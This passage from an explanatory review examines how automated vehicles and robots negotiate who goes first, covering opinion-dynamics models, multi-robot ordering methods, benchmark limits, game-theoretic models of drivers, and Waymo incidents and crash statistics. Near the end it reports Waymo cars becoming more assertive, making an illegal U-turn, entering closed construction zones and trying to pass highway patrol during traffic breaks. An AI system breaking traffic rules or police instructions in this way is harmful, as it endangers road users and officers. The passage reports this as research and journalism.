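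In the charging-bay equations, a brief misreading need not change the result. If a robot's opinion is near 1, it stays positive as long as the robot reads the other's opinion as below about 0.43. If the robot keeps reading the other's opinion as 1, its own opinion changes sign after about 0.27 seconds. Small errors therefore have no lasting effect, but the robot can still give way to a partner that is clearly committed.

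The result for two opinion-guided cars is weaker evidence about identical cars than it appears, because each car received its own random bias, and these biases could have broken the tie without noise. The researchers do show that cars with the same strategy can settle on either order in separate runs of the same encounter. They also ran ten cars through a simulated neighbourhood, and all reached their goals without a collision or deadlock, but the planner assumed that each car met at most one other at a time.

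### Testing the assumptions

The vehicles need the same list of admissible behaviours and compatible ways of grouping them, but they don't have to agree in advance on who goes first. Qi and colleagues compare this shared knowledge to traffic conventions. Cars from two companies might not have it. For example, if one company's software allows a car to reverse out of the passage and the other's doesn't, the other company's car has no correct group for that movement. In the street simulations, each car also knew the other's destination, which removed uncertainty about intent.

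The other vehicle must take part in one of the admissible outcomes. A driver who blocks the passage and refuses to move does not meet this requirement. A driver who always goes first does, because the ego vehicle can yield. This ability to yield makes coordination reliable, but it also lets such a driver win every encounter, as they would against the car that always yields.

Strong preferences can also stop two opinion-guided vehicles from choosing different options. Suppose both charging-bay robots have the same bias b, which Qi and colleagues place inside the tanh function. If b is above about 1.5, both opinions can settle near 1, so both robots go left. A company that gave all its cars a strong bias towards going first could therefore bring back the standoff.

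Opinions also need time to settle, and a car can infer another's opinion from its motion only after a delay. If each charging-bay robot sees the other's opinion as it was δ seconds ago, equal opinions near zero change at the rate 6z(t) − 9z(t − δ). They die out only if δ is below about 0.125 seconds. With a longer delay they can grow, and both robots may lean the same way at once. Making all the rates ten times slower would raise the limit to about 1.25 seconds, but a difference of 0.001 between the opinions would then take about 3 seconds to reach 0.1. A car at 5 m/s would travel 15 metres in that time.

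### More than two vehicles

The guarantee covers two agents and choices with two options. With three cars, pushing opinions apart doesn't necessarily produce a consistent order. *Opinion-Driven Decision-Making for Multi-Robot Navigation through Narrow Corridors* (Alghamdi and Park, 2025) instead gives each robot an opinion about every possible order, so with four robots, each holds 24 opinions. Each robot compares the others' recent paths with the paths it would expect under each order, and its opinions move towards the order the others seem to be following. The robot then picks an order at random, with higher probabilities for orders it favours.

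In simulations with two to four robots, close to 100% of runs succeeded, even when each robot considered only one other robot at a time. No runs succeeded when the robots treated one another as stationary obstacles, but that is a very weak comparison. The starting opinions can also include a convention, such as favouring robots closer to the corridor. With that convention, the closest robot went first in all 30 simulations of one three-robot scene.

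The 2025 paper *Symmetry-Breaking in Multi-Agent Navigation* has robots learn strategies for passing around one another. It reports good results in dense, symmetrical scenes, in simulation and with real robots. However, the robots received one another's states directly, and the paper leaves adapting to different numbers of robots to future work.

The October 2026 method of Sinhmar and colleagues works for groups of any size without a list of possible crossing orders. Each robot keeps to its planned path and changes only its speed. It calculates when it and each nearby robot would enter and leave the area where their paths conflict. If those times overlap, the robot due to arrive earlier tends to speed up and the later one to slow down. More serious conflicts affect their speeds more. These changes widen the gap between arrival times, which reinforces the order. The researchers prove that,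 under their conditions, the group settles on a consistent order and every robot gets through in finite time. The order must form well before any robot reaches the shared space, so robots that change speed slowly need to detect one another from further away.

In 250 simulations with 4 to 32 robots, every robot reached its goal while keeping the safety distance. The researchers also tested six real robots crossing the same area. In two of these runs, each robot's starting position differed by only 0.8 to 2.5 cm, yet the robot that went first in one run went last in the other. No robot has a permanent advantage, but a person watching could hardly predict the order at the start.

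The proof requires every robot to cooperate and use the method, so it doesn't cover traffic with human drivers. It also excludes head-on encounters, because changing speed alone cannot get two robots past each other on the same line. Two cars facing each other across a narrow passage would still need a planner to find a place for one of them to wait.

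## What tests and robotaxi service show about robustness and efficiency

A robust planner stays safe whichever equilibrium the other drivers follow, and an efficient one loses little time doing so. Researchers measure robustness by counting collisions, near misses and hard braking. They identify near misses by a short time to collision or a short post-encroachment time, which is the interval between one car leaving the shared space and the next entering it. They measure efficiency by delay, the number of standoffs and missed gaps, which the car could have used safely but let pass.

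Safety and comfort can improve together. When Khakpour and colleagues raised the penalty on predicted conflicts in their simulated encounters, collisions became rarer and typical peak braking fell from 2.5 to 1.9 m/s², because the cars adjusted earlier. It is harder to make driving safer while also reducing delay.

### How an average score hides the trade

Suppose the ego vehicle meets another driver at the narrow passage 1,000 times, and the other driver goes in half of those encounters. The table compares three policies using the delays assumed earlier, with a crash counted as 100 seconds. The last policy relies on a sign of the other driver's choice that is right 99 times in 100.

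| Policy | Crashes | Both cars wait | Average delay without crashes | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yield | 0 | 500 | 7.0 s | 7.0 |
| Always creep | 0 | 0 | 4.0 s | 4.0 |
| Follow the sign | 5 | 5 | 2.0 s | 2.5 |

Following the sign has the best average score, but it is the only policy that crashes. It would rank below creeping if a crash counted as more than 394 seconds, so the ranking depends on the penalty chosen for a crash.

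A plot with crashes on the horizontal axis and delay on the vertical axis shows the two separately. Creeping lies directly below always yielding, with as many crashes but less delay, so it is better. Following the sign causes even less delay but more crashes, so neither it nor creeping is better on both measures. Adjusting a planner's level of caution traces a curve on this plot. If one planner crashes less than another but takes longer, the two may be on the same curve at different settings. The first would then be more cautious but no better at coordinating. Hu and Fisac's comparison of probing planners is more informative than most because they ran each planner at several settings.

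### Simulated people and recorded traffic

Strategy alignment, contingency games and Hu and Fisac's planner were all tested mainly against simulated people whose behaviour came from the same kind of game solver that the planner used, which favours the method. In the earlier speed example, A expects B to approach at 4 m/s if it means to yield and at 5 m/s if it means to go. If simulated drivers who yield do approach at about 4 m/s, A can tell what B intends after a few readings. But if real drivers slow down only to 4.5 m/s when they yield, their speed fits both predictions equally well, and A learns nothing from it however long it watches.

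Simulations that generate people's behavior from the planner's own model can't show how often that model's assumptions hold. Bansal and colleagues' robot, which infers the equilibrium a person is following, did well with simulated people but had more safety stops than the robots it was compared with when tested with six real people. A fairer simulation would generate people's behavior from a different model than the planner's.

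Recorded traffic contains real human behaviour, but it doesn't react to the ego vehicle. Replaying it can therefore end standoffs that real drivers might have continued, and can also add crashes that would not happen. For example, if the ego vehicle waits longer than the driver it replaces, a recorded car may hit it from behind when a real driver would have braked.

### What closed-loop benchmarks reveal about negotiation

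In a closed-loop test, the simulator carries out the planner's latest action and updates the scene, and the planner must then respond to the result. The table lists widely used benchmarks, following the comparison in *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark of the same name.

| Benchmark | Scenes | Other traffic |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | Recorded | Reacts by rules |
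| Waymax | Recorded | Reacts by rules |
| CARLA | Artificial | Reacts by rules |
| NAVSIM | Recorded | Does not react |
| Bench2Drive | Artificial | Does not react |
| nuPlan-R | Recorded | Reacts by a learned model |

Papers from 2026 still rely on nuPlan and CARLA. The other cars usually follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets a car's speed from the gap and relative speed to the car in front and does not consider traffic from the side. In one junction scene from Peng and colleagues, a rule-based car coming from the right always takes the right of way without treating the ego vehicle as something it could interact with, so a planner can't negotiate with it. Rahmani and colleagues add that these rules reproduce the overall flow of traffic better than the differences between individual drivers.

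Some nuPlan results suggest that a planner's score hardly depends on whether the other cars react to it. *MDG* (2025) lists PDM-Closed, a leading rule-based planner, at 92.8 out of 100 when the other cars do not react and 92.1 when they do. A high score in either mode is therefore weak evidence that a planner can settle who goes first.

Peng and colleagues replaced the rule-based cars with a model trained on recorded traffic, and the rankings changed. The table gives their results for difficult scenes, and its last two columns cover learned traffic only. A run avoids major failure if its score is above zero. It passes every core measure if it gets more than half the maximum score on each one, including safety, comfort and efficiency.

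| Planner | Average score, rule-based traffic | Average score, learned traffic | Avoided major failure | Passed every core measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the human driver | 68.8 | 85.9 | 91.5% | 78.7% |
| PDM-Closed | 75.2 | 67.3 | 80.9% | 46.7% |
| PlanTF, trained by imitation | 60.3 | 73.4 | 79.4% | 67.3% |
| Diffusion-Planner, trained by imitation | 68.8 | 75.7 | 84.2% | 64.7% |

In rule-based traffic, PDM-Closed outperformed a replay of the human driver's actual path. This result reflects the traffic more than the planner, because the human's path made sense among drivers who responded as people do, and the rule-based cars did not respond that way. In learned traffic, PDM-Closed did worse than both imitation planners. It avoided major failure about as often as PlanTF, but passed every core measure in far fewer scenes.

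Even the extra measures don't separate robustness from efficiency. Peng and colleagues count both a severe collision and almost no progress as major failures, so a planner that crashes in a tenth of scenes would have the same success rate as one that gets stuck in a tenth of scenes.

Learned traffic also has a bias. The traffic model uses the same type of neural network as Diffusion-Planner, and it may favor planners that, like it, imitate recorded drivers. Peng and colleagues show that their simulated cars match the times to collision in real traffic more closely than rule-based cars do. This is evidence about ordinary driving, but it doesn't show how the simulated drivers would respond to a car that refuses to yield, a situation that is rare in recordings.

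### Trials with people

Trials with real people avoid these problems, but most are too small to measure safety. The driving trials described earlier had at most twenty drivers. If a planner crashes in one of every 1,000 encounters, a trial needs about 3,000 encounters to have a 95% chance of including at least one crash.

These trials are better at showing how people change their behaviour, for example by yielding less often as they get used to a car, but most of the drivers were in simulators. Trautman and colleagues' cafeteria trial was larger and took place in a real crowd, but it used a slow robot.

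### Level-k reasoning as a rival to equilibrium

Game-theoretic planners assume that people behave roughly as an equilibrium predicts. The main alternative in driving research is level-k reasoning, in which people think only a few steps ahead. *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network* (2019) defines a level-0 driver as one who ignores what others will decide, and a driver at each higher level as one who assumes that everyone else is one level below and chooses the best response.

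Suppose a level-0 driver at the narrow passage goes. A level-1 driver expects this and yields, and a level-2 driver expects others to yield and goes. When a level-1 driver meets a level-2 driver, they pass without conflict. Two level-1 drivers both wait, and two level-2 drivers both go. Level-k reasoning can therefore explain miscoordination between drivers who each reason correctly from a wrong assumption. It also gives each driver a single action, so the driver doesn't have to choose among equilibria.

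The ego vehicle still faces uncertainty, now about the other driver's level of reasoning. *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments* (2019) cites experiments suggesting that most people reason at level 1 or 2. Its automated car starts with equal probabilities for the two levels and updates them as it observes the other driver, much as other planners update a belief about equilibria. In that paper, level-0 drivers treat other vehicles as stationary obstacles. A different assumption about them could reverse who yields at every higher level.

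### Do drivers follow equilibria?

Early comparisons with real traffic were limited. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2019) illustrates its model's realism with two scenes from the same intersection in Alberta, one with three vehicles and one with four.

In *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality*, Sarkar and Czarnecki (2020) made a much larger comparison. They used a drone to film a busy intersection with traffic lights in Waterloo, Canada, and tracked 3,649 vehicles and 264 pedestrians. For every turning vehicle, they set up a new game each second. In each game, drivers first choose a manoeuvre, such as turning or waiting for oncoming traffic, and then a path for it.

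Sarkar and Czarnecki fitted 25 models of three kinds. In the first kind, drivers ignore one another's reasoning. The second mixes such drivers with level-1 drivers. In the third, drivers aim for a Nash equilibrium but make errors, and worse errors are less likely. The Nash models fitted the recorded manoeuvres best. They were also better than the others at predicting manoeuvres left out of the fitting, except for the Nash model in which drivers imagine only one path for each manoeuvre by another vehicle, which predicted worst of all 25. Sarkar and Czarnecki therefore recommend one of the simpler models for a planner that can consider only one such path.

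This is good evidence that drivers take one another's interests into account, but weak evidence that they agree on an equilibrium. When a game has several equilibria, the model measures each driver's error against whichever one fits that driver best. At the narrow passage, going and yielding each belong to an equilibrium, so neither would count as an error, even if both drivers chose to go and collided.

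Khakpour and colleagues (October 2026) compared their calibrated game with a different set of models. After they fitted ten parameters to each recorded vehicle, the game reproduced the recorded positions with an average error of 1.00 m. This is little evidence about equilibria, because the two variants without a game reached 1.03 and 1.05 m. The models differed more in prediction. When they were given only each vehicle's route, the game's average error was 0.93 m lower than that of a model that learns a driver's reward from recordings, and 3.61 m lower than that of SUMO, a standard traffic simulator with built-in priority rules. In a separate test where the models were also given each vehicle's final position, no model was significantly better than the game. Khakpour and colleagues didn't test a level-k model.

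Most of the prediction error was in timing rather than steering, and some of it came from traffic lights whose phases were not recorded. The most direct evidence about equilibria comes from only eight pairs of vehicles left out of the fitting, in which one driver had to accept or refuse a gap. Given where each vehicle would end up, the game correctly predicted which would go first in seven of the eight. Random guessing would do at least that well about 3.5% of the time, but a simple rule such as "the nearer car goes first" might do just as well. So few drivers came close to a conflict that the recordings were not enough to estimate how strongly most of them wanted to avoid one.

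In *Choose Your Game Wisely*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) asked whether interacting drivers change speed at the same time or in turn, a simpler question that doesn't require a cost function. They extracted about 11,900 encounters from six sets of recordings, covering motorways, junctions and roundabouts. They counted a change once a vehicle's speed had differed from its expected speed by more than 0.3 m/s for 0.4 seconds. If all the changes fell within 0.4 seconds of each other, they called the encounter concurrent.

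Depending on the recordings and the type of encounter, 34–59% of encounters were concurrent and 34–55% were sequential. In the sequential ones, the order in which the vehicles acted was stable in 80–100% of cases, although "stable" allows one reversal. Li and colleagues conclude that simultaneous games and leader-follower games each suit some encounters. These data therefore give little support to a planner that fixes one vehicle as leader for every encounter.

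It is harder to tell whether drivers were responding to each other. Li and colleagues found a measurable response in about 41% of the cases they could assess, which excluded vehicles that never responded. In the other 59%, the second vehicle began to change speed before the first one did. About 64% of the responses came within 0.4 seconds, which is quick for a reaction to another car. In Khakpour and colleagues' fitted game, drivers typically took 1.3 seconds to react to one another. Some of the apparent responses may be anticipation, or both drivers reacting to the same thing, such as a queue ahead.

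Li and colleagues say that their evidence is about timing and does not establish that drivers play equilibria. A stronger test would need many close encounters in which either driver could go first. Researchers could then check how often both drivers' early movements suggest the same driver will go first.

### The San Francisco standoff of December 2025

Robotaxis meet far more people than any trial could, but the public record of individual encounters is poor. On 6 December 2025, a bystander filmed three Waymo cars blocking a dead-end street in San Francisco. KGO-TV's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) describes two cars that appeared to have hit each other and a third that had stopped while approaching from the other direction. In KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*, Waymo says that two of its cars made "minor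 contact at low speed" during a multi-point turn. The cars were empty, and a worker came to deal with them.

The scene is weak evidence of identical vehicles being unable to settle who goes first, though it resembles that problem, because the video shows what happened after the contact. The two cars may have stayed put because they had touched, not because each was waiting for the other to move. The third car had no room to pass, so stopping was right under any equilibrium. The contact might have resulted from each car's planner predicting that the other would wait, but a misjudged distance while reversing would look the same. Distinguishing these explanations would require the cars' logs, with each planner's predictions just before the contact.

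KTVU also spoke to residents of another neighbourhood who complained of regular Waymo traffic jams. One said that people could be stuck for 10 to 15 minutes. On the day of that report, several of the cars had blocked traffic in both directions because one had trouble entering a garage. These accounts show that the cars sometimes delay other people, but not how often, or how many of the delays involve a dispute over who goes first.

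### Waymo's move towards assertive driving

In 2025, Waymo changed how its cars negotiate with other drivers. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reports that the cars used to wait if they reached a stop sign at the same time as another driver. Chris Ludwick, a Waymo product manager, told her that the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary for the service to grow in San Francisco's busy traffic, and that overly passive cars become disruptive.

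One of his examples is a delivery truck stopped in the lane. Traffic rules forbid crossing a double yellow line, but they also forbid obstructing traffic, and a human driver would go around the truck. Waymo's cars now do too. A regular passenger told Bindley that she had once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car, but would now take a Waymo downtown without hesitation.

People outside the car also noticed the change. A pedestrian said he was surprised when a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he had passed in front of it. Bindley writes that a Waymo at a four-way stop set off together with the car beside it instead of waiting its turn. In September 2025, police stopped another Waymo for an illegal U-turn.

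A car that always waits is slow, but other drivers can learn that it will wait. When Waymo changes that policy, a driver who still expects its cars to wait may go at the same time as one of them. Drivers learn about the change one encounter at a time, so miscoordination could rise for a while, even if the new policy works better once they are used to it.

### What the crash data show

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. By its count, they had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers over the same distance, and 82% fewer with any reported injury. The comparison covers surface streets, adjusts for where in each city the cars drive, and counts crashes regardless of fault.

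| Type of crash with a reported injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Between vehicles, sideways | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Between vehicles, front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

Crashes at intersections, where drivers most often have to settle who goes first, fell the most of any type in the table. Front-to-rear crashes fell least and make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Some could have been caused by the car's caution, if drivers behind did not expect it to brake or hesitate. They could equally have been caused by inattentive drivers whom the car could not avoid. The totals don't show which vehicle hit the other.

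An earlier Waymo update, at about 170 million miles, reported the same 82% reduction in injury crashes. The reduction over the next 100 million miles must have been similar for the combined figure to stay at 82%. Those miles came after Bindley's article, which gave the total as 100 million, so assertive driving doesn't seem to have led to a large increase in injuries. But the software also changed in other ways, and nobody has published a comparison with cars that kept the old settings.

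The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, independently estimated Waymo's crash rate in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, the rate was 68% below that of human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher. The data run from 2021 to 2024, when the cars were more cautious, so they don't measure the effect of the 2025 change.

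Neither set of figures measures efficiency, because neither includes delays, missed gaps or standoffs. A standoff without contact doesn't appear in crash reports. IIHS points out that companies must report crashes to the federal government but not the miles they drive. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable crash rates for its competitors.

### When a police officer changes the order

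California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from freeways from 11 November 2026, according to Paoletto (2026), *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. One reason was that the cars kept entering closed construction zones, which has little to do with negotiating with other drivers. The other was a different kind of interaction, in which a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles during a traffic break, when officers weave slowly across all the lanes to hold everyone back. Waymo then paused freeway trips in its other markets. According to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, the restriction will stay until the company corrects the problems. It does not affect the city streets where the crash comparisons come from.

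During a traffic break, drivers have to infer that the usual convention about overtaking has briefly changed and that nobody may pass the police car. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls that his first traffic break confused him, but he stayed behind the police car because its lights and swerving made it clear enough that he shouldn't pass. A planner could forecast the police car's path very accurately and still fail here if its hypotheses cover only where that car will go next, and not whether other cars may pass it.

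The Waymo recall that Hogan describes, carried out through a software update, also covers intersections where an officer directs traffic by hand. The officer replaces the traffic light as the signal that coordinates drivers in a correlated equilibrium, which works only if every driver recognises the instruction. A robotaxi that misses the gesture and follows the traffic light may start moving just as the officer waves someone else through.
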